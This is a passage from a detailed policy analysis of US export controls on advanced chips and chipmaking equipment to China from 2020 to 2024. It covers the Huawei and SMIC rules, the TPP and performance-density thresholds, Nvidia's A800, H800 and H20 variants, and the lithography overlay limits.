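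In May 2020 BIS responded with a version of the foreign direct product rule written for Huawei. It applied to chips that Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed and that a foundry made with certain American equipment, software or technology, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2020). The rule treated a machine as a "major component" of a factory if it was essential to making the chip to Huawei's specifications (WilmerHale 2020), so one essential American machine could bring a foundry under the rule. Foundries had until 14 September to ship certain items already in production, according to Thompson Hine.

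This rule still depended on who had designed the chip, so Huawei could buy standard chips designed by other companies and made by the same foundries. In August, BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed that condition, extending the rule to standard chips. BIS said it wanted to stop Huawei's attempts to get round the controls, according to Covington (2020).

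TSMC complied, which Khan took as evidence that the approach worked. The United States had therefore gained authority over chips from a Taiwanese factory, but not over the Dutch machine that might print them, because the two were subject to different legal tests. ASML's machine fell outside this authority because its American parts were worth too little. Under the Huawei rule, BIS needed to show only that American tools had been essential somewhere in a chip's production, regardless of the value of any American parts in it.

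### The SMIC listing

Huawei could also turn to SMIC, which already supplied it with some components. On 18 December 2020 BIS added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List, citing evidence of dealings between SMIC and the Chinese military industry. Suppliers then needed a licence to send these companies any item subject to US export rules. But BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes", which it defined as 10 nanometres and below, including EUV technology. Officials would review other applications case by case.

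The word "uniquely" excluded most equipment from the clause. If a machine also had a use in an older process, an exporter could argue that advanced chips did not uniquely require it, and nearly every machine in a fab has such a use. Immersion DUV machines, for example, print chips from 45 nanometres down to 7, and many etching, deposition and inspection machines are even less specific to one process. The main exception is EUV machines, which the Dutch government had already withheld from SMIC.

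The rule also did not list the items it covered, an uncertainty that two law firms, Hughes Hubbard and Miller & Company, pointed out at the time. Case-by-case review did not make up for this, because Khan found that licensing officers typically approved the applications they reviewed this way. SMIC could therefore keep expanding its 14-nanometre production and use many of the same machines for finer processes. In July 2022 analysts took apart a Bitcoin mining machine and found a chip that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process.

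BIS could instead have used Khan and Flynn's proposed wording, which covered lithography equipment "capable of" working at 45 nanometres or below. That would have included immersion DUV machines regardless of their other uses. The rule would have been simple to apply, but it would also have stopped sales to fabs that make only ordinary chips.

For equipment that is hard to tie to one process, Khan suggested basing the licence decision on the buyer's factory. Officials would refuse a licence if the factory made chips at 16 nanometres or below and grant one if it made only older chips. He thought buyers were unlikely to move the machines to another factory in secret, because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's help to install. As a further safeguard, officials could refuse any company that owned an advanced chip factory, or insist on inspections. In October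 2022, BIS adopted a test based on the factory.

### Objections and replies

Equipment makers had a lot of revenue to lose. By Khan's figures, China provided 29 percent of Applied Materials' revenue, 18 percent of Tokyo Electron's, 16 percent of both Lam Research's and KLA's, and 15 percent of ASML's. Khan and Flynn replied that the world would need the same number of chips wherever fabs made them. If China built fewer fabs, other countries would build more and buy the same machines. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, had said much the same after the EUV sale fell through, when he said the company would ship the machine to another customer.

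The reply is convincing for EUV, which all of the few companies able to use it want. It is weaker for older equipment, because Chinese subsidies had led to purchases that no one else would have made. Khan accepted that those sales would disappear and suggested public research funding equal to the firms' lost gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of the goods). He did not extend the reply to finished chips. Private buyers in China spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, and he warned that broad controls on these could do severe and irreparable harm to the American industry.

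Critics also argued that controls would push China to build its own machines. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), later argued that by making American suppliers look unreliable, the government had "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace them and diverted money from American research. Another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, replies that China set out to end its dependence on foreign equipment long before the controls. American Affairs disputes this account, arguing that China had not always pursued self-reliance aggressively.

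China's early spending supports both sides to some extent. Official plans called for domestic equipment, but one state fund put 65 percent of the first $12.7 billion it spent, up to 2017, into fabs and 8 percent into equipment and materials. The fabs then spent much of their money on foreign machines. The goal of making equipment domestically predated the controls, but the government had not yet funded it on a large scale.

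The controls would also help Chinese toolmakers find customers, since fabs that cannot buy from Lam Research have a reason to work with AMEC. But Khan expected the controls to hurt the toolmakers more than they helped, because without advanced fabs China would train fewer engineers and its toolmakers would have nowhere to test advanced machines. He also preferred to control many chokepoints at once. If only lithography were restricted, China could spend billions of dollars a year on that one problem and import the rest, whereas replacing everything at once might seem too expensive to attempt. This argument assumes that China would compare the cost with that of imports, which a government that no longer trusts its suppliers may not do.

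The plan depended most on other governments. If the United States acted alone, Chinese fabs could buy many kinds of machine from Japanese or European firms instead, and even a delay in licensing could make them switch. CSET later examined the risk that American toolmakers would move production abroad to avoid the controls. It expected Taiwan to hesitate over restrictions on advanced chips. Agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement would be slow, since its members include Russia.

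Khan proposed a smaller group of the countries that make the equipment, with research money to compensate them. If the Dutch refused to join, the United States and Japan could control other machines, such as those for atomic layer etching and inspection. He regarded the foreign direct product rule as a last resort, partly because it imposed on allies, though he thought threatening to use it might bring them to negotiate.

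Events have supported this objection more clearly than the other two. Preventing the sale of a single EUV machine involved only one other government, yet the talks began in 2018 and continued into July 2019. The dispute over immersion DUV machines, which bring ASML far more business in China, has lasted longer. In April 2026, the Republican chairman of the House China committee was still asking the administration to curb ASML's sales of lithography machines to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

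## The first limits on AI chips, 2022 and 2023

In the autumn of 2022, after its measures against Huawei and SMIC, the United States began to restrict the finished chips that anyone in China could buy. The first restrictions became public on 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, and stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. The companies identified these as Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI250 series. Nvidia told investors it would also need a licence for any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips.

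On 7 October BIS turned this comparison with the A100 into numerical thresholds. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the control list entry 3A090. From 21 October, exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it reached both 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance and 600 gigabytes per second of data transfer to other chips. Officials would review applications with a presumption of denial. A new foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to chips that foreign foundries made with American technology.

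### The two tests of October 2022

The arithmetic test used an early version of what BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP). Exporters took the number of operations a chip could do per second, in trillions, and multiplied it by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

312 × 16 = 4,992

which is 4 percent above the limit.

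Designers can build an AI chip to work with longer or shorter numbers. Shorter ones are less precise but faster to process. The A100 does 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits, and multiplying the trillions of operations by the number of bits gives 4,992 in both cases. If BIS had counted only operations, the same chip would have rated four times as high at 4 bits as at 16. Adjusted peak performance, the existing unit for supercomputers, would have excluded operations on such short numbers.

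BIS used a chip's theoretical peak speed, with every part working at once, and took the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. It made an exception for sparse matrices, which contain many zeros, and counted only the speed for dense ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that recent Nvidia chips can save work if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Nvidia advertises twice the normal speed for such matrices.

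The second test concerned the links between chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on one job, and they have to exchange results at every step. A chip with slow links may spend much of its time waiting. Gaming processors can do a lot of arithmetic but usually lack fast links, so the second test kept them exempt from the control. The threshold of 600 gigabytes per second covered traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections except those to its working memory. That exception was necessary because a good gaming card exchanges about 1,000 gigabytes per second with its memory.

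Kendler, the official in charge of export administration at BIS, explained the rule to exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022). Kendler said that the United States had previously tried to stay a certain distance ahead of its competitors in important technologies, but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The Chinese military could use AI for planning, logistics, electronic warfare and intelligence, and the Chinese authorities could use it for surveillance. BIS had nevertheless written the limits to cover only the most advanced chips that then existed. When an exporter asked how BIS defined AI, Kendler answered that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI.

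According to Worldcrunch, both numbers obviously came from the A100. Nvidia's statement to investors and the chip's specifications support this, since the A100's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Basing the rule on an existing product made it easy to write, but also showed Nvidia how little it had to change the chip to comply.

### The A800 and the H800

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so a designer could avoid the requirement by lowering either number. Nvidia lowered the link speed, which mattered less to its customers. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that the company put a new chip for China, the A800, into production in the third quarter of 2022, at about the time the rule came out. Its links ran at a total of 400 gigabytes per second, equal to eight of the A100's twelve links, which run at 50 gigabytes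 per second each. The other important specifications were the same or nearly so, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*.

Nvidia then made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. It also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific computing but hardly at all for AI.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Arithmetic score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 limits |
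|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No |

The H800 scored more than three times the arithmetic limit, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

The cut in link speed on the A800 caused a smaller cut in training speed. A chip can send one set of results while it calculates the next, so the transfer adds time only if it takes longer than the calculation. Suppose each step of a training job needs 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and the transfer takes 40 milliseconds over the A100's links. On the A800 the transfer takes 60 milliseconds, and the step still takes 100. If the transfer took 90 milliseconds on the A100, it would take 135 on the A800 and slow the job by about a third. But engineers can often divide the work so that less data has to move.

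SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* reports that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of the two chips to China, and that they performed almost identically to the originals in real AI applications. For about a year, then, the rule did little to limit the computing power that Chinese companies could buy.

### The revision of October 2023

In October 2023, Thubron's *Nvidia H800 faces potential China export ban as US strengthens rules* cited a Reuters report that the government was about to restrict chips just below the limits. BIS released the new rule on 17 October, and it took effect a month later. BIS (2023) wrote that it had learned of more chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. The new rule removed the link test, which CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* said had "proven too easy to game".

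With the link test gone, the limit of 4,800 alone would have covered the A800 and H800. But a designer could still have offered a chip with a score of 4,700, and customers could have bought more of them. BIS wanted to prevent buyers from combining a larger number of smaller data-centre chips into something as powerful as the restricted ones. The obvious remedy was a lower limit, and CSET, which checked more than 100 chips against the new rule, thinks officials probably wanted to go down to 1,600. That limit would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, which the government did not want to control, so BIS added two criteria: performance density, and whether the seller designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

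It also rewrote the arithmetic measure and gave it its present name:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The A100 does 156 trillion of these computations per second at 16 bits, which gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same score as before.

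The bit length is now that of the longer input to the multiplication, whereas in 2022 it was the longest of any input or output. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results in 32 bits, so the A100 would have scored 9,984 on a literal reading of the 2022 definition. BIS evidently did not intend that, since its own example of a chip at the limit performed 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits.

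Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, counting only dies made with non-planar transistors. The new version of 3A090 combined it with TPP in four tests:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | If designed or marketed for data centres | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence | Notification |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence | No control if TPP is below 4,800 |
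| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification | No control |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification | No control if TPP is below 4,800 |

The last two columns show what an exporter had to do before shipping to China. BIS was most concerned about the chips in paragraph a. It considered those in paragraph b less powerful, but thought a buyer with enough money could still train large AI systems on them. It created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for the paragraph b chips and the fastest gaming chips. The exporter had to notify BIS and wait 25 days while officials decided whether to object. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year. CSET calls this an expedited licence and points out that nobody outside the government knew what standard the officials would apply.

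The data-centre test depends partly on how the seller markets the chip. According to CSET, officials and company lawyers look for features that only a data centre needs, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and for claims in data sheets and press releases. But a seller can change its press releases, and a buyer can put gaming cards into a server. The limit of 4,800 guards against this, since any chip above it needs at least a notification. BIS also wanted to avoid controlling more gaming chips as they improved, so it did not control chips below 4,800 unless the seller aimed them at data centres.

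### What performance density measures

Density is a rough guide to how modern a chip is. A newer process fits more transistors into each square millimetre, so the same area can do more arithmetic, usually with less electricity. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 on 815 square millimetres, a density of about 2.5. It would have needed a licence under a limit of 1,600 on TPP alone. Under the 2023 rule it needs neither a licence nor a notification, because the rule covers chips with that TPP only if their density is at least 3.2.

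The density test also covers chips that a designer has divided into smaller ones. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 on 814 square millimetres, a density of 19.4. If Nvidia split the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800, and a buyer could connect four of them to get the original computing power back. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4, and paragraph a.2 would apply.

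If Nvidia divided the design into ten chips, each would have a TPP of 1,582, below the lowest limit whatever its density. But the seller could not put the ten back together before shipping because, as CSET explains, exporters have had to calculate both measures since 2022 for the most integrated form of the product, up to a whole circuit board. The buyer would have to connect ten separate boards, and moving data between boards is slower and uses more power than moving it within one chip. BIS accepted that some buyers might do this. A limit low enough to prevent it would have covered a great many ordinary processors.

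A designer can also lower the density by making the die larger without adding arithmetic units. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip, has a TPP of 1,936 on 294 square millimetres. Its density is 6.6, so it needs a licence. To get the density below 3.2 and avoid the control altogether, Nvidia would have to enlarge the die to just over 605 square millimetres. A wafer holds about 200 dies of the present size but only about 90 of the larger size. Defects in the empty area would do no harm, so the yield need not fall. But Nvidia would pay for more than twice as much advanced silicon per chip with no gain in performance.

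Designers can add hardly any silicon to the largest chips, because a lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's dies had often come close to the limits of fabrication before the company began joining two dies in one package in 2024. A second die would provide more area, but it would also need advanced silicon.

Nvidia would have to add advanced silicon because BIS counts only dies with non-planar transistors. If all silicon counted, Nvidia could reach the same performance density on paper much more cheaply by adding 311 square millimetres from an old planar process to the L4's package. Ordinary packaging would also distort the measure, because the silicon base that carries an H100 and its memory stacks is larger than the processor but does no arithmetic.

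The definition left unclear which memory counts towards the area. In a November 2023 briefing summarised by CSET, Kendler clarified that exporters should count the whole area of a non-planar logic die, including its caches (small, fast memories built into the processor), but not separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A designer who needs more area can therefore fill it with cache, which makes the chip faster at some tasks, so lowering density is less of a drawback than the example of empty silicon suggests.

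### Five chips under the 2023 limits

Applying the four tests to Nvidia's products gives very different results:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence (a.1 and a.2) |
| L4 | 121 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | Licence (a.2) |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Notification |
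| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |
| V100 | 125 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | None |

The H100 exceeds both limits in paragraph a by a factor of more than three. Its TPP alone puts it under paragraph a.1, so changing its links or die area would not exempt it. The H800 has the same TPP and die area, so it was controlled in the same way.

The link test had kept the RTX 4090, a gaming card, out of the 2022 control, even though it does slightly more 16-bit arithmetic than an A100. Under the new rule, its TPP and density both reach the limits in paragraph a, but it needed only a notification because Nvidia does not sell it for data centres. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700, which is below the 4,800 at which a gaming card needs a notification.

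Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, with specifications just within the limits. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 at which paragraph b.1 applies. Paragraph b.2 applies from 1,600, but only to chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20 has 2.9. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 has a density below 3.2 only if its die is larger than about 750 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print. The H20 uses as much advanced silicon as an H100 but has 15 percent of its arithmetic performance. Nvidia could presumably have reduced the cost by using some dies with too many defects for an H100.

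The 2023 rule required a much larger cut in computing speed than the 2022 rule had. The H800 kept all of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed, while the H20 lost 85 percent of it. But the 2023 rule no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the H800's speed. The rule did not limit memory speed either, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's.

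The limits are fixed while the best chips keep improving, so the gap between them grows. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of dense 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles about every 1.43 years. They estimated the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at a factor of 23.6, and expected changes in US policy to reduce it to 3.54.

### Comments from industry

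BIS had published the 2022 rule without first releasing a draft for comment, and received 43 relevant comments afterwards. Many of those on 3A090 were about how to calculate the score. One commenter pointed out that the rule did not define "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Another asked whether "bitwise operations" included any data processing, in which case the chips in a network router might qualify. A third asked about programmable chips, which have no fixed calculating ability until the customer configures them.

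BIS agreed the measure was ambiguous. It considered writing a guide to the calculation, as it had for adjusted peak performance in 2006, but decided with its technical advisory committee to simplify the definition instead. It also said it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment such as routers. When a commenter asked how to calculate the link speed, BIS replied that it was keeping this parameter, but the new text of 3A090 no longer contains it. The reply may have been left over from an earlier draft.

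Another commenter found it inconsistent that the list now had a second limit on computing performance while the old one on whole computers was still in force. BIS answered that the old limit, measured in adjusted peak performance, applies to many processors together, while the new one, 3A090, applies to a single chip. Exporters also objected that a single restricted chip could bring a whole civilian computer under the control. BIS kept this provision because sellers could otherwise avoid the chip limits by shipping the chips inside computers.

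A more basic objection was that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, which American controls hardly affect. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but replied that advanced chips were critical for others, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers used to design them. It justified restricting sales to all civilian buyers as well by citing China's policy of military-civil fusion, which in its view made it much harder to tell civilian from military customers.

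In the 2023 rule, BIS still sought to limit the links between chips. It asked companies for designs that would let customers use AI chips in small groups but not in the large clusters needed for the most capable models. In its example, up to 256 chips could exchange data at full speed, but data moving into or out of the group would be limited to one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each chip would check cryptographic signatures from the others, using keys in tamper-proof hardware. BIS suggested that products with such a safeguard could be exempt from 3A090. The safeguard would restrict large-scale training far more than the 2022 link test, which still allowed the A800 to exchange data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second. But the exemption would be safe only if buyers could not disable the hardware, and BIS asked for proposals that would be difficult to circumvent.

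### Peak arithmetic and useful performance

One objection that manufacturers raised to the supercomputer limits in 2000 was that a processor's theoretical speed can be a poor guide to how fast it does real work. The comments on 3A090 that BIS summarised do not include this objection, but it also applies to TPP, because memory often can't keep up with the processor. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth doubles every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At that rate, it grows less than threefold in five years, while 16-bit arithmetic speed grows about elevenfold, so more and more jobs will leave part of the processor's arithmetic capacity idle.

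The reasons for using peak arithmetic are mainly practical. An exporter can work out TPP from a data sheet before selling any chips, and officials can check the result. A test program would measure real speed, but it has the same flaws as it had for supercomputers. Sellers also have a commercial reason not to understate the peak, because customers compare the same figures. Peak arithmetic is also a reasonable guide to performance in training, where the chip does many calculations with each number it reads from memory. Training was what BIS mainly wanted to restrict in 2023.

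Peak arithmetic speed is a worse guide to inference, which means running a model after training. When a chip produces text for a few users at a time, it does little arithmetic with each number it reads, so memory often limits its speed. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes the H20 as a powerful chip optimised for inference and mostly exempt from the controls. It argues that the limits date from a time when inference contributed little to developing the most advanced models. Developers now use inference to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. The objection to using peak arithmetic has therefore become considerably stronger since 2023, and a chip with a low TPP can still be valuable for the work BIS wanted to restrict.

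## Controls on chipmaking equipment, 2022 to 2026

A country that cannot buy the best AI chips can try to make them, so the rule of October 2022 covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. BIS placed a countrywide control on a few kinds of deposition machine. For everything else it used a test based on the buyer's factory, much as Khan had proposed. Exporters needed a licence to send anything under US jurisdiction, even a spare valve, to a building in China where they knew a company was making advanced-node chips. They also needed a licence if they knew a machine was going to a chip factory but did not know how advanced the factory was.

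The rule also barred American citizens and residents from supporting production in these factories without permission, even if the goods involved were foreign. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA pulled engineers out of Chinese factories within days, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

### What counts as an advanced factory

BIS wrote separate tests for three types of chip. A factory is advanced if it makes any of the following:

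| Type of chip | Test in October 2022 | Test since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Node of 16 or 14 nm or less, or non-planar transistors | Unchanged |
| NAND flash memory | 128 layers or more | Unchanged |
| DRAM | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections through the die |

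NAND flash, the memory that keeps data in phones and solid-state drives when the power is off, stacks its cells in layers. Manufacturers increase its capacity mainly by adding layers, which anyone with an electron microscope can count. YMTC, the leading Chinese maker, was bringing a 232-layer chip to market when the 128-layer limit came in, so its factory was clearly covered.

The DRAM limit was much harder to apply. A DRAM chip is a grid of memory cells, and the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. But the grid has several sets of lines with different spacings, and the manufacturer decides which spacing to quote. Many quote none and use labels such as "1x" and "1y" instead. CXMT described its first process as 19 nanometres, just outside the limit. An American company that wanted to supply a DRAM factory in China therefore depended largely on the customer's description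 of its process.

In December 2024 BIS replaced the half-pitch with two quantities that an analyst can measure on a finished chip: the area of one memory cell and the number of bits stored per square millimetre. In the usual layout, a cell takes up six times the square of the half-pitch. At 18 nanometres that is

6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres,

and BIS set the new limit at exactly 0.0019. It set the limit on density at 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The definition was now physical, but it was still roughly as strict as the old one.

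Six weeks later BIS tightened both limits to the values in the table and added the test for the vertical connections that stacked memory needs. TechInsights took apart a CXMT chip from that period and found that it stored 16 gigabits on about 67 square millimetres, or 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre. The December density limit would have missed this chip, but the January limit covered it. Rewriting the test in physical terms made it possible to check, but BIS still had to know what CXMT was making to set the right limit.

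### Seven nanometres without EUV

Khan and Flynn had expected that Chinese fabs without EUV machines would not get beyond 7 nanometres. They could still get as far as 7, however, and a formula for the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure helps to explain how:

smallest half-pitch = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. The constant k depends on how well engineers handle the rest of the process, such as the mask and the light-sensitive coating. For dense lines, k cannot fall below 0.25, and good fabs reach about 0.28.

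In air the numerical aperture can never exceed 1. The water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35, so the smallest half-pitch is

0.28 × 193 / 1.35 = 40 nanometres

and the finest lines repeat every 80 nanometres. The same calculation for an EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, gives a half-pitch of about 11.

In a 7-nanometre process, the finest wires repeat every 40 nanometres and the transistor fins about every 30. An immersion machine cannot print either pattern in one exposure. A fab can print every other line, etch those lines into the wafer, and then print the remaining ones in the gaps. Alternatively, it can print temporary lines 80 nanometres apart, coat their sides with a thin film, and etch the temporary lines away. The film on each side remains, so each printed line produces two lines, spaced 40 nanometres apart. To make fins 30 nanometres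 apart, the fab prints lines 120 nanometres apart and doubles them twice.

Doubling produces long parallel lines, which the fab must then cut into pieces with further exposures. ASML estimated in the mid-2010s that the critical layers of a 7-nanometre process would need 34 lithography steps with immersion machines alone, compared with 9 with EUV. A 28-nanometre process needed only 6. Every step takes machine time and risks ruining the wafer. If each step spoiled 2 percent of the dies, 83 percent would survive 9 steps but only 50 percent would survive 34.

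The exposures also have to line up. Overlay is the alignment error between one pattern and the next. Suppose a fab uses two exposures to print wires that are 20 nanometres wide and 20 nanometres apart. If the second exposure lands 3 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nanometres. Wires that are too close can short-circuit, and a cut in the wrong place can sever a wire that the circuit needs.

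The method is still practical. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, which entered volume production in 2018, used no EUV. SMIC could do the same with the immersion machines it already owned, and the chip that analysts found in a Bitcoin mining machine in July 2022 suggested that it had. But mining chips are small and consist of one simple circuit repeated many times, so some observers doubted that SMIC could make anything more demanding.

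In August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights concluded that SMIC had made the phone's main processor using an improved 7-nanometre process. A phone processor combines many kinds of circuit, and Huawei needed millions of these processors. The phone went on sale while Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, was visiting China. The next month, she told Congress that the government had no evidence China could make such chips at scale.

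Noon (2024), in *How Washington Can Save its Semiconductor Controls on China*, complains that Chinese propagandists used the phone to argue that resisting China's advance was futile. He replies that China's chip industry still needs Western inputs. The phone supports the narrower conclusion that refusing to sell EUV machines did not keep SMIC from making 7-nanometre chips, because immersion machines were enough. It revealed little about SMIC's costs or yield. AI processors are a harder test of both, since their dies are several times larger than a phone processor's.

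### The overlay limit

Governments that wanted to restrict immersion machines had to decide which ones. The US control list uses the resolution formula, with k fixed at 0.25, and covers machines that score 45 nanometres or less. An immersion machine scores 36, and a modern machine that uses the same wavelength without water scores about 52, so the test separates the two types well. But every modern immersion machine has the same wavelength and aperture, so new and old models get the same score. The models differ mainly in speed and overlay.

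The rule-writers chose overlay and set the main limit at 1.5 nanometres. The limit applies to "dedicated chuck overlay", the alignment error between two patterns printed by the same machine with the wafer on the same chuck, the table that holds it. This is a machine's best case, and errors are larger when a fab moves wafers between machines, as it normally does to save time.

| ASML machine | Dedicated chuck overlay (nm) | Controls on sales to China |
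|---|---|---|
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 | Dutch licence since September 2023 |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 | Dutch licence since September 2023 |
| NXT:1980i | 1.6 | US licence for advanced factories from November 2023; Dutch licence since September 2024 |
| NXT:1970i | 2.0 | US licence for advanced factories from November 2023; Dutch licence since September 2024 |

The limit of 1.5 nanometres fell between two ASML models, the 1980i and the 2000i, but it did not match a boundary between manufacturing processes. TSMC had developed its immersion-only 7-nanometre process before the 2000i was on the market, so machines of the 1980i's generation were evidently good enough. A fab with a less accurate machine can also measure more wafers and correct for the errors, or keep each wafer on one machine, though it loses time and some yield. The limit therefore made 7-nanometre production more expensive for a fab without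 the newer machines but did not prevent it.

BIS responded in October 2023 with a second band, from above 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres, which covered the 1970i and 1980i. It claimed authority over foreign machines in this band if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced factory in China. The threshold that applied to ASML's EUV machine in 2018 had been 25 percent American parts. BIS exempted machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list.

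The Dutch government used that exception to recover control. In September 2024 it added the two models to its own export control list, so ASML applied for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. ASML kept selling the models to ordinary Chinese factories under Dutch licences.

### The Dutch and Japanese rules

For the first nine months after October 2022, only American companies had to observe the new equipment controls. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to impose their own, neither of which names China. Japan's rule took effect on 23 July. It covers 23 types of equipment, including 11 for deposition, and requires a licence for exports to any country outside a group of about forty friendly ones. The Dutch rule followed on 1 September and covers immersion machines within the 1.5-nanometre limit and some deposition equipment.

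Chinese companies had seven months between the agreement and the Dutch rule, and ASML could keep delivering under existing licences until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales was 14 percent in 2022 and 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023. It rose to 24 percent in the second quarter and 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was filling old orders, having met less than half of Chinese demand while supplies were short. That probably explains part of the increase, but Chinese buyers also had good reason to take delivery early, because the newest immersion machines were about to become unavailable. A lithography machine can work for well over a decade, so the machines sold in 2023 will affect Chinese production into the 2030s unless they break down.

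The allied rules were also looser than the American ones on servicing after a sale. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the policy newsletter ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs, including machines the companies can no longer sell there. ASML and Tokyo Electron can therefore maintain tools in factories known to make advanced chips, while the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot.

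### The December 2024 rule

By 2024, Chinese companies were building more factories and funding domestic toolmakers to replace what the controls had cut off. BIS cited both when it issued its next large equipment rule on 2 December 2024. The rule added about two dozen types of machine to the controls and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply with most of the new equipment entries. It also covered software keys, the codes that unlock a program or a machine. A key now needs a licence whenever the program or machine it unlocks does, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by renewing access to design software already in China.

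BIS also added two foreign direct product rules for equipment. One applies to certain machines bound for China and other arms-embargoed countries, and the other to a much wider range of goods bound for particular companies on the Entity List. Modern chipmaking equipment contains many chips, and almost every chip in the world comes from a factory that uses American tools. Under both rules, BIS can treat a whole machine as subject to US law if it contains such a chip, wherever the manufacturer built it. BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some thirty other countries, so the rules mainly affected suppliers in places such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore.

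The Entity List additions published on the same day included many Chinese toolmakers. Noon had proposed in April 2024 that the government list these companies with their subsidiaries and suppliers, apply the foreign direct product rule to them, and forbid Americans to work with them. That December, BIS did not list AMEC, the etching company whose machines TSMC had used.

### Named factories or the whole country

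Buyers have had easier ways around the factory test than moving delicate machines in secret. Khan expected in 2021 that they would not take that risk, and the test looked precise at the time. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that SMIC had connected a restricted building to an unrestricted one with a wafer bridge, so a machine could stay where the exporter delivered it and still work on advanced chips. A factory can also start with older processes and move to finer ones after its immersion machines arrive.

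Equipment suppliers complained that they could not tell which factories the test covered, and they asked BIS to publish names. BIS cited this request as one reason for its long list of December 2024. It also acknowledged that rules designed to affect advanced chips without disturbing ordinary trade tend to be more complex than broad ones. Names on a list are easy to look up, but a list includes only the companies the government is willing to name. The December list did not include CXMT, China's most important DRAM maker.

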